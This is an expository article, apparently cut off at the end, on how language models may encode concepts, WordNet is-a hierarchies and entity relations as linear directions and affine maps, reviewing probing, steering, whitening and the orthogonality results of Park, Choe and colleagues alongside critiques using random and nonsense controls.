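# How language models encode is-a hierarchies and entity relations as linear structure

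## Vectors, directions and linear maps in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The model stores what it has learned in long lists of numbers, called vectors, and in the matrices that transform them, rather than in a table of facts. Many researchers have reported that some of these vectors follow simple rules of linear algebra. They have mostly studied is-a relations ("an owl is a bird") and relations between an entity and one of its attributes ("the capital of France is Paris"). The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

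### From text to a next-token probability

A language model given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, feed-forward blocks process each position by itself, and both add their results to the vector already there. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, while Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) studies both.

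The two most important positions in this text are "Tower", the last token of the name, and "in", the last token of the text. The earlier layers gather what the model has stored about the building at "Tower", and the final layer produces the state at "in" from which the model predicts "Paris". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses a middle-layer state at "Tower" to represent the subject and the final-layer state at "in" to represent the object.

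The model also holds one fixed output vector (or unembedding vector) for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of the final hidden state with an output vector, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, gives that token's score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here x is the text, f(x) is the final hidden state, g(y) is the output vector of token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Suppose vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, the final state is (2, 1), and the vocabulary contains only Paris (2, 1), London (1, 1) and Rome (1, 0). The scores are 5, 3 and 2, and the formula gives Paris a probability of 84%, London 11% and Rome 4%. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores. The logarithm of the odds of Paris against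 London is 5 − 3 = 2, which is also the dot product of the state with the difference between the two output vectors.

### Three claims that share the word "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. Three claims matter for is-a relations and facts about entities, and any one of them can hold where another fails: a concept is a direction, a hierarchy is a geometric relation between concept vectors, and a relation is an affine map from subject to object.

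If a concept is a direction, moving a hidden state along it should change that concept and nothing else. Suppose the output vectors are man (−1, 0), woman (1, 0), king (−1, 2) and queen (1, 2). A final state of (−1, 1) gives king a score of 3, queen and man 1 each, and woman −1. Adding (2, 0) to the state changes the scores to 3 for queen, 1 each for king and woman, and −1 for man. The odds of queen against king and of woman against man both rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, while the odds of queen against woman stay the same. Adding this vector changes the first two odds equally because queen − king and woman − man are the same difference. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that, more generally, two differences between output vectors are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the log-odds of the two word pairs stay proportional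 in every context.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that all concepts behave this way, is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts behave this way, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore ask anyone making such a claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the concept and the test data, which seems reasonable.

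Directions alone are not enough to represent a hierarchy. Unlike "male", "animal" has no natural opposite, so no difference between two words' vectors can represent it. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) give each concept a vector with a definite length as well as a direction, and prove that hierarchy then appears as right angles. In the example from their conference talk slides, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". To see how this works, suppose the vector for "animal" is (2, 0) and the vector for "bird" is (2, 1). Their difference is (0, 1), which has a dot product of zero with (2, 0), so going from "animal" to "bird" adds detail without changing the "animal" part. If "bird" were (3, 1) instead, the difference would be (1, 1) and its dot product with "animal"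 would be 2, so the two would not be perpendicular, even though the direction for "bird" might still be a good one.

Testing the rule requires a list of which concepts fall under which others. Researchers usually take this from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words that G. A. Miller described in 1995. WordNet links words by is-a relations, so "owl" leads up through "bird" and "animal" to "organism". Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

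The softmax formula uses the dot product of a hidden state with an output vector, but not the angle between two output vectors. Doubling the first number of every output vector and halving the first number of every final hidden state leaves all the scores unchanged, and therefore the model's predictions too. But it turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular. Two models can therefore behave identically even though different vectors are perpendicular in each, so any claim about angles has to come with a rule for choosing coordinates. Park and colleagues use the causal inner product, a rule from their earlier work. Their proofs also start from the softmax formula, which involves only the last layer, so they do not cover the middle layers, where, as Lee and colleagues point out, experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure.

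The last claim is about relations, such as "is in the city of", which takes a subject, the Eiffel Tower, to an object, Paris. If the relation is an affine map, the same matrix W and vector b apply to every subject. The map takes the subject's state s to Ws + b, which predicts the object. Suppose the Eiffel Tower's state is (1, 2) and the Colosseum's is (3, 0), W swaps the two numbers and then doubles the second, and b is (1, 0). The map then takes the Eiffel Tower to (3, 2) and the Colosseum to (1, 6). If these states predict Paris and Rome, the map is correct for both subjects.

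Two right answers would be weak evidence, however, because an affine map of the plane has six adjustable numbers, enough to send any three subjects to any three objects unless the subjects lie on one line. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, an affine map has almost 17 million. A fitted map should therefore be judged only on subjects left out of the fitting.

The sum king − man + woman ≈ queen is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so Ws + b becomes s + b. With b = woman − man = (2, 0), king (−1, 2) goes to (1, 2), which is queen. A constant offset moves every subject by the same amount in the same direction, so two different points stay different, and it cannot take both Paris and Lyon exactly to France. A matrix can do this by flattening the dimension in which they differ. Is-a relations are many-to-one in the same way, with owls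 and sparrows both going to "bird". An offset would also fail for the two landmarks, because the required shift is (2, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−2, 6) for the Colosseum. When Hernandez and colleagues tried a bare offset on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, it reproduced the model's answers less often than a full affine map did.

### Linear by design and linear by accident

The affine map comes from an earlier method designed to make relations linear. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, with no added b. It trains both so that multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix gives a vector close to that of the correct answer. The training objective rewards results that are closer to the right concept than to the wrong ones, because minimising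 only the distance to the right concept could shrink all the vectors to zero.

One of Paccanaro and Hinton's tests was arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9 with wrap-around, so that 9 + 3 = 2. A person can solve this by hand in two dimensions by placing the digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and representing "+3" as a rotation of 108 degrees, which takes 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252 degrees). Paccanaro and Hinton trained their system on 70 of the 90 possible facts, and it answered all 90 correctly. Its learned vectors formed an equivalent circle with the digits in a different order. A constant offset could not represent "+1", because adding 1 ten times returns to the starting digit, but adding the same nonzero vector ten times does not.

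Their other test used two family trees with 112 facts, such as Jennifer being Colin's aunt. Three numbers were enough to represent each person. With 12 facts withheld from training, the system still got everything right, even when the withheld facts included both of Colin's aunts, so it must have learned from the other facts what "aunt" means and where these people belong in the tree. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) extended the method to trees and lists. Hernandez and colleagues later reused the name "linear relational embedding" for affine maps they fit to an already trained language model.

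In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that the word vectors of a recurrent language model had nearly constant offsets between words related in the same way. Such a model processes text word by word and carries a running state along. Theirs was trained only to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, with no objective that called for linear structure. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and picked the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the same direction. Their best vectors correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", where guessing gets a small fraction of one percent.

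Word2vec, introduced the same year, made these sums famous. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) dropped the full language model and trained vectors only to predict nearby words. The training objective contains no analogies, but the researchers say they designed the architectures to preserve linear regularities, so the result was not entirely accidental. One design, Skip-gram, correctly answered 55% of the analogy questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives an example closer to facts about the world: Madrid − Spain + France lies nearer to Paris than to any other word.

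The scoring raised word2vec's results a little because the search skipped the words in the question. "King" could never be the answer to king − man + woman, even if the offset was so short that "king" was still the nearest word. Results also depended heavily on the questions. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, another well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% on one kind of analogy test and less than 30% on a larger one called BATS. Such offsets exist, probably as a by-product of which words tend to appear together, but they are not a general rule for word vectors.

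### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Researchers look for linear structure with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier or map trained to read information from hidden states. An intervention changes a hidden state to test whether the model's output changes as predicted. Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two methods. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but it cannot show that later layers use it.

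Probe results also depend on how the researcher defines the property being probed. Lee and colleagues describe a network that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours", so the board was linearly readable relative to the player whose turn it was.

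A probe's accuracy also depends on whether it is trained to predict the true labels or the model's own answers. Valer and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether sentences were subjective. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer (0.64). Yet a linear probe on the sentence's hidden state, taken before the question, predicted the model's answers, including most of the wrong ones, with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.47 for a probe trained on shuffled states.

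In the landmark example, an intervention would try to change the model's answer from Paris to Rome. The map sends the Eiffel Tower's state, (1, 2), to (3, 2), which corresponds to Paris, and Rome corresponds to (1, 6). We work backwards through W to find the required change to the subject's state, (2, −2), which gives (3, 0), the state of the Colosseum. If the model completes the sentence with "Rome" when given this altered state at "Tower", the map has captured something that the model's own computation depends on. Hernandez and colleagues run this kind of test alongside a simpler check of whether the map and the model give the same answer.

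The best direction for a probe is often not the best direction for an intervention. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by (1, 1), but the first number has ten times the variance of the second within each group. The direction that separates the groups best is then (0.1, 1), which gives the first number little weight even though the concept shifts both numbers equally. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions ranging from the average difference to the best separating direction, for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models from different families. They scaled each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, because otherwise a direction could appear better just by disrupting the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for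 changing the output were either the same as the best probing directions or closer to the average difference.

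## Is-a hierarchies in a model's output vectors

Choe and colleagues' proof of the right-angle rule for hierarchies builds on earlier work by three of the same four researchers. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out what it means for a model to represent a concept as a direction, and which coordinates make the angles between such directions meaningful. They dealt only with concepts that have two opposite values, such as male and female. The later paper extends their method to concepts without an opposite, such as "animal".

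### Reading a concept and changing it

In both papers, a concept is something that depends on the text so far and affects the next word. In a text about a woman on a throne, the concept "female" applies, which makes "queen" more likely than "king". Word pairs that differ only in sex, such as king and queen or man and woman, define the concept.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and language are causally separable because the words king, queen, roi and reine cover every combination. The contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

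Park and colleagues distinguish the direction used to read a concept from the direction used to change it. The reading direction is a difference between output vectors. Suppose king is (0, 0), queen (2, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (3, 1). The reading direction for sex is then (2, 0), which equals both queen − king and reine − roi. The reading direction for language is (1, 1). The dot product of a final hidden state with (2, 0) is the log-odds of queen against king.

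Adding (2, 0) to the state would be a poor way to change only the sex of the next word. It would raise the log-odds of queen against king by 4, but also the log-odds of roi against king by 2, making the French word more likely relative to king. A direction that changes only sex must have a positive dot product with (2, 0) and a dot product of zero with (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions.

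### Why whitening

Because angles depend on the choice of coordinates, Park and colleagues add the requirement that causally separable concepts be perpendicular. They call a dot product that meets this requirement a causal inner product. They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, this product makes the direction for reading each concept coincide with the direction for changing it.

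Park and colleagues use the vocabulary to find such coordinates, because finding them concept by concept would take reliable directions for thousands of concepts. If you draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, you learn very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman, though the two might be correlated in ordinary text. If the same holds for all separable concepts, whitening the output vectors makes the concepts' directions perpendicular.

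In the four-word example, whitening replaces each output vector (x, y) with (x − y, 2y), apart from a shift and a rotation, which do not affect angles. King, queen, roi and reine move to (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the corners of a square. The difference for sex is now (2, 0) and the difference for language is (0, 2), so they are perpendicular. To keep every score the same, each hidden state (a, b) must become (a, (a + b)/2). This takes the changing direction (1, −1) to (1, 0), which points the same way as the reading direction.

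But whitening is not the only solution. Stretching the square into a rectangle would also keep sex and language perpendicular, though it would change other angles, such as the one between the diagonals. The amount of stretching can be chosen freely for each dimension, and Park and colleagues admit that they have no principle for choosing it. They pick the amounts that give a simple formula.

The researchers tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts, most of them from the BATS analogy test. For each word pair, they compared the difference between the two words' vectors with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, including country to capital, the differences aligned with that average much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. After whitening,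 most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mainly among related concepts, such as verb forms. When the researchers added the male-to-female direction to the final state for "Long live the", "Queen" replaced "king" as the most probable next word. When they added more of that direction, "king" fell out of the top five.

### From a direction to a vector with a length

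Choe and colleagues define "animal" by the set of words that have that attribute, such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept falls under another if its set of words lies inside the other's. Because this definition uses only set inclusion and not meaning, it causes a difficulty in the experiments.

As before, moving a hidden state along the "animal" direction must make animal words more likely without changing any causally separable concept. In a hierarchy, it must also preserve the relative odds of concepts below "animal", such as "mammal" and "bird". A direction that favoured mammals over birds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

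The proof applies this requirement to single words. Adding the animal direction to a state changes the log-odds of "dog" against "tiger" by the dot product of that direction with the difference between their output vectors. This change must be zero, so "dog" and "tiger" have the same dot product with the direction, and so does every other animal word. By the same argument, "car", "flower" and all other non-animals share a common value. The odds of "dog" against "car" must rise, so the value for animals is higher. The dot products therefore take only two values across the vocabulary, say 7 for animals and 2 for everything else. Subtracting one fixed vector from every output vector doesn't change any prediction, so we can shift the lower value to 0, which leaves 5 for animals.

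Choe and colleagues stretch the animal direction, which has length 1, to the length of this gap, b. The resulting concept vector has a dot product of b² with every animal word, here 25, which is also its dot product with itself. If we project the output vectors onto the concept vector, every animal word lands on its tip and every other word lands on zero. Subtracting one concept from another makes sense once concepts have lengths as well as directions.

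### Which vectors are perpendicular

A parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between its child's vector and its own. For example, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal", but not to the vector for "mammal" itself.

By the two-value rule, adding mammal − animal to a hidden state changes the scores of all mammals by one amount and those of all other animals by another, while the scores of non-animals stay the same. The difference is therefore the direction for "a mammal rather than some other animal", a contrast that falls under "animal". Moving along "animal" must leave this contrast unchanged. In causal coordinates, the same direction is used to read a concept and to change it, so the dot product of animal with mammal − animal must be zero.

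Choe and colleagues derive three more right angles in a similar way:

- animal is perpendicular to bird − mammal, the difference between two of its children;
- animal − plant is perpendicular to bird − mammal;
- mammal − animal is perpendicular to dog − mammal, so successive steps down the tree are perpendicular to each other.

The difference between a child's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the child's vector is therefore the squared length of the parent's plus the squared length of the difference, so concept vectors get longer further down the tree. The cosine between parent and child (the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones) equals the parent's length divided by the child's, so it is always positive.

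Suppose the concept vectors are animal (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0), bird (2, −1, 0) and dog (2, 1, 1). Then mammal − animal is (0, 1, 0) and bird − mammal is (0, −2, 0), and both are perpendicular to animal. The difference dog − mammal is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both mammal and mammal − animal. The vectors for animal and mammal themselves have a dot product of 4 and a cosine of 0.89, so they are not perpendicular.

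Suppose four words have the output vectors "dog" (2, 1, 1), "cat" (2, 1, 0), "robin" (2, −1, 0) and "car" (0, 0, 0). Adding a vector to the final state changes the words' scores as follows.

| Vector added | dog | cat | robin | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal (2, 0, 0) | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| mammal − animal (0, 1, 0) | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| bird − mammal (0, −2, 0) | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| dog − mammal (0, 0, 1) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

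The first row multiplies the odds of each animal against "car" by e⁴ and leaves the odds between animals unchanged. The second raises the odds of dogs and cats over robins, and the last raises the odds of dogs alone.

These numbers have the right angles but don't satisfy the two-value rule. The dot product of mammal with "robin" is 3, but it should be 0 because a robin is not a mammal. Replacing every 1 and −1 in the second position with 2 and −2 corrects this and keeps the right angles. Mammal becomes (2, 2, 0), which has a dot product of 8 with "dog" and "cat" and 0 with "robin" and "car". The vectors for mammal and bird are now perpendicular, even though both contain the animal vector.

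### Categories as shapes

A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one concept vector at each corner. The definition also allows unnatural categories, such as dog, sandwich and running. Choe and colleagues prove that for natural categories, the polytope is a simplex (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can assign any combination of probabilities to the values.

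For three values, such as mammal, bird and fish, the argument is that the vectors should form a triangle. A push towards the fish corner, at right angles to the opposite side, then makes fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird. If the three vectors lay on one line, no push along that line could do this. When Choe and colleagues plotted all 256,000 tokens of Gemma-2B in the space of such a triangle, the animal words gathered near their corners, and the triangle was perpendicular to the vector for "animal". WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", so for these plots the researchers had ChatGPT-4 produce more familiar word lists and checked them by hand. The triangle alone is weak evidence, because almost any three points in a space of 2,048 dimensions form one, so the positions of the words are more informative.

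### WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3

The main experiments used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. The researchers represented each concept with words that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and left out concepts with too few such words. They merged a parent with its child if it had only one, and used only one parent for a child that had several.

To estimate a concept vector, the researchers subtracted the average output vector from all output vectors and whitened the result. They then found the concept's direction with a version of linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the mean of the concept's word vectors but gives less weight to directions in which those vectors differ from one another. For example, dogs and eagles differ in many ways that have nothing to do with being animals, and this weighting is meant to reduce the influence of those differences.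 The length of the concept vector is the average projection of the word vectors onto the chosen direction. Because there were far fewer words than dimensions, the researchers also had to stabilise the estimate of how the word vectors vary. Using the mean alone, which is the simplest estimate, gave noisier projections.

For the first test, the researchers fitted each vector on 70% of the concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it. In theory, the projections, measured in units of the vector's length, should be 1 for the held-out words and 0 for random words. The averages were close to these values for most concepts, but each concept's words were spread around their average, so the two-value rule holds only approximately. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words' projections also fell to about 0. So the words of a WordNet concept share a direction that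 extends to words not used in the fitting.

The second test measured how much a push along a parent contrast changes the odds between pairs of words. Choe and colleagues report these changes in log-odds, with standard deviations across word pairs:

| Direction added | Words compared | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | plants and animals | 5.13 ± 1.17 |
| plant to animal | mammals and reptiles | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
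| fluid to solid | fluids and solids | 9.83 ± 1.11 |
| fluid to solid | crystals and foods | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | scientists and contestants | 14.42 ± 0.95 |
| scientist to contestant | athletes and players | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Adding the plant-to-animal vector multiplies the odds of a typical animal against a typical plant by about 170 and, on average, does not favour reptiles over mammals. The odds do change for individual pairs, and a change of one standard deviation (1.22 in log-odds) multiplies the odds of a particular reptile against a particular mammal by 3.4. The test is also less demanding than it looks. The change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, so it is the same for any text and can be calculated without running the model on any. For this table, the researchers also estimated the vectors from all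 the words, including the ones they then compared.

Next they compared the cosine similarity of every pair of noun concepts with the distance between them in WordNet. Close relatives had similar vectors, as they expected. Shuffling the output vectors destroyed the similarity between siblings, such as mammal and bird, but not between parents and children, because the words for "mammal" were still a subset of the words for "animal". The sibling similarity is therefore better evidence that the vectors reflect meaning. It does not have to follow from Choe and colleagues' theory, although they argue that it does because siblings share their parent's vector. The corrected example above shows that siblings can also differ enough to cancel out the part they share.

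In the test for right angles, the cosine between parent and child − parent was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the researchers repeated the measurement with a randomly chosen concept in place of the parent. The cosine was then far from 0. This rules out the possibility that all vectors in the space are perpendicular to each other, but it was an easy test to pass. If a child c and a random concept r are unrelated, the dot product of c − r with r is about −|r|², so for vectors of equal length the cosine is about −0.71 regardless of what the concepts mean.

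The result at first failed a harder test, because the cosine stayed near 0 even when the output vectors were shuffled. Choe and colleagues explain this with a short calculation, using plain means, which shows that nested sets of random vectors are enough to produce the right angle. Suppose a child has m words and its parent has n, including those m, and suppose all the output vectors are random, perpendicular to one another and of squared length d. The dot product of the two means is then d/n, and so is the parent's squared length. Subtracting the second from the first gives the dot product of the parent with child − parent, which is therefore exactly zero.

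They then estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosine moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with the real ones. The same calculation predicts a similar value, −0.24, for a child with half as many words as its parent. The evidence that the right angles reflect meaning is therefore a gap of about 0.2, which is large in a space of 2,048 dimensions but much less impressive than the first plots suggest. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* goes further and argues that both the right angles and the polytopes appear practically everywhere.

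When the researchers only subtracted the average and skipped the whitening, the cosines were no longer close to 0. This fits their theory, which predicts right angles only under a causal inner product, but it also means the result depends heavily on the free choice of coordinates that Park and colleagues made for convenience. The verb hierarchy in Gemma and the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3-8B gave results similar to those for the Gemma nouns.

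None of these tests explains where the structure comes from. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar geometry from how often words appear near one another, without assuming that concepts are exactly perpendicular.

### How far the result reaches

The method only works for concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, because his name takes more than one token. The same restriction excludes most people, places and organisations.

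The theory also covers only the last layer. Choe and colleagues call the geometry of the inner layers an important open question, since whitening the output vectors gives no coordinates for them. The pattern seems to occur in the inner layers too. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.72 between parent and child across layers and WordNet pairs, and about 0 between the parent and the difference child − parent. If the right angle were exact, a cosine of 0.72 would mean that a parent's vector is 72% as long as its child's. The differences of two siblings from their parent had a cosine of about −0.30, which is close to what averaging alone would produce. If a parent's vector is the mean of four children's vectors, and the children's differences from it are equally long, the average cosine between those differences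 is −0.33.

The theorems are also conditional. Choe and colleagues prove what must follow if a model has a perfect linear representation of "animal", but not that it has a linear representation at all. The spread in their measurements shows that the representations in real models are at best close to perfect, and small errors can matter when someone uses such vectors to change a model's output.

Three of the four researchers have since questioned whether straight lines are the right way to move. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) show that, compared with a simple blend of two final states' predictions, the straight path between the states gives more probability to tokens that are plausible under both states and less to those likely under only one. Suppose one state gives Paris a probability of 79%, Berlin 1% and "the" 20%, and another swaps the two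 cities' probabilities. Halfway along the straight line, each token's score is the average of its two values, so its probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the original two. This makes "the" the most likely word at 53%, with 24% for each city.

Something similar happens when researchers steer a model by adding a probe's vector directly to a hidden state. When they tried to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains" this way in Gemma-3-4B, part of the probability shifted to the unrelated word "to" before the change was complete. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the hidden state into the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, adds the probe's vector to this average, and then finds the hidden state that corresponds to the result. They prove that, among all states with the same probe reading, this one changes the original predictions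 least. For the same verbs, dual steering moved the probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

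## Control tests with invented categories and untrained vectors

If right angles between concept vectors reflect what a model has learned about animals and plants, they should disappear when the categories are nonsense or the model is untrained. Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong, Kayal and Schoots tested both cases in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post for the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. They conclude that the right angles and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They are right about the polytopes, and most of the plots are weak evidence, as they say. But high dimension alone doesn't produce the right angle between a parent's vector and the vector from parent to child. That right angle does fail their tests, though some other results in Choe and colleagues' hierarchy paper pass them.

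### The same plots for nonsense

Golechha et al. ran the code from Choe et al. with the same settings on two new sets of words. The first contained emotion words that ChatGPT had sorted under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The second had five nonsense categories of about 100 words each; one category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". In another test, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones, as in a model before training.

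The plots looked much like the originals. The nonsense categories formed simplices, and the random output vectors gave both right angles and polytopes. Joy words were spread around zero on the sadness axis. The critics considered this wrong because joy and sadness are opposites, so they expected negative values.

However, Choe and colleagues' theory predicts zero. By the two-value rule, every word outside the category, including both "bliss" and "carburettor", has a dot product of zero with the sadness vector. Subtracting the sadness vector from a hidden state makes sad words less likely without favouring joyful ones. Adding joy − sadness instead would favour joyful ones. The critics are right that this makes it impossible to steer a model both ways along one axis, but the limitation follows from defining a concept by its members and doesn't show that anyone measured it wrongly. It also isn't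 obvious that the two vectors should be opposite, since a text about feelings makes both sad and joyful words more likely than "carburettor".

Park, the first author of the hierarchy paper, replied under the post that one of the emotion plots did not show that sadness is perpendicular to sadness − joy, as its caption claimed. The critics had not estimated a vector for joy. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy. Two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0 and 0.71. So sadness is not perpendicular to sadness − joy, and the 0.22 suggests that joy and sadness have something in common, presumably that both are emotions.

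### Why the plots look alike

A commenter on Golechha and colleagues' post asked why the nonsense plot should look different from the original. In the original plot of "animal" against "mammal", the mammal words help to determine both axes, so they are bound to have high values on both. Likewise, the words in the toaster category help to determine both the toaster axis and the axis for all nonsense words. The commenter also found that the code removes the "animal" part from the mammal vector before using it as the vertical axis, so the axes are perpendicular whatever the angle between the two concept vectors.

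A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. If we give 100 words random vectors in 2,048 dimensions and use the mean of those vectors as the concept vector, each word contributes a hundredth of the mean. Because random vectors are nearly perpendicular, that share accounts for almost all of the word's dot product with the mean. In units of the concept vector's length, the 100 words' projections onto it average about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Projections of words left out of the mean average about 0, with the same spread. The two groups hardly overlap, although the 100 words have nothing in common except being on the list.

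The polytope plots have the same weakness. Choe and colleagues estimated the vectors from all the words, including the ones they plotted, so words would gather near the corners even if the categories were meaningless. The shape is no better as evidence because, as Golechha and colleagues point out, a polytope with fewer corners than the space has dimensions has no volume in that space, so another random vector will practically never fall inside it. Park answers that the paper's contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which polytopes follow naturally. This is a reason to accept the definition, but it doesn't make the triangles informative.

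The size of the shape may be more useful. One reader repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. We would expect this if animal words share a component, because unrelated vectors largely cancel when averaged, while a shared component keeps its full length.

The same problem affects the test in which Choe and colleagues added a contrast, such as plant to animal, and calculated how the odds between words changed. With two invented categories of 100 random words each, and an added vector of length 1 like theirs, the log-odds of a word in one category against a word in the other change by about 6.4 ± 1.4. The log-odds between words in two halves of the same category change by 0 ± 1.4. Choe and colleagues obtained 5.13 ± 1.17 for plants and animals, and −0.06 ± 1.22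 for mammals and reptiles. The comparison is rough, since larger categories give smaller changes and theirs did not have exactly 100 words. Still, their results are weak evidence without the same calculation for invented categories, or for words left out of the fitting.

### Bleggs and rubes

To explain the right angles, Golechha and colleagues use a made-up vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They assume that whitening makes all six output vectors perpendicular, and we can give each a length of 1. They place the tokens in an arbitrary hierarchy, where a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

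The post represents "blegg" by the sum a + b + c and "lant" by a. It then states that blegg is perpendicular to lant − blegg, but with these vectors the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2. The sum is too long. Choe and colleagues' method gives a concept vector roughly the length of the mean of its words, so blegg should be (a + b + c)/3. This vector's dot product with each blegg is 1/3, which is also its squared length, as the two-value rule requires. With rube as (d + e + f)/3, the three identities in the post all hold:

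- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

Choe and colleagues also subtract the average output vector before whitening. This gives every pair of tokens the same slightly negative dot product instead of zero, but the three identities still hold.

So the critics' point still holds after the correction, because in a vocabulary like this, any list of words satisfies the two-value rule perfectly, and the theorems about hierarchies apply to any nested lists. Finding all the predicted right angles would provide no evidence about what the model encodes.

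Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its output vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue the identities will still hold approximately. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma. They therefore say a cosine should be clearly smaller than this to count as a finding.

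Whitening forces token vectors to be nearly perpendicular on average. If the whitened vectors all have the same length, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs of tokens must be 1/√n, whatever the model has learned. But this average covers about 33 billion pairs, and related words such as "dog" and "cat" make up so few of them that they can be far from perpendicular without noticeably changing it.

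### Nested word lists produce the right angle

High dimension alone would break the rule that a parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. The rule requires the dot product of parent and child to equal the parent's squared length, but two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space have a dot product near zero.

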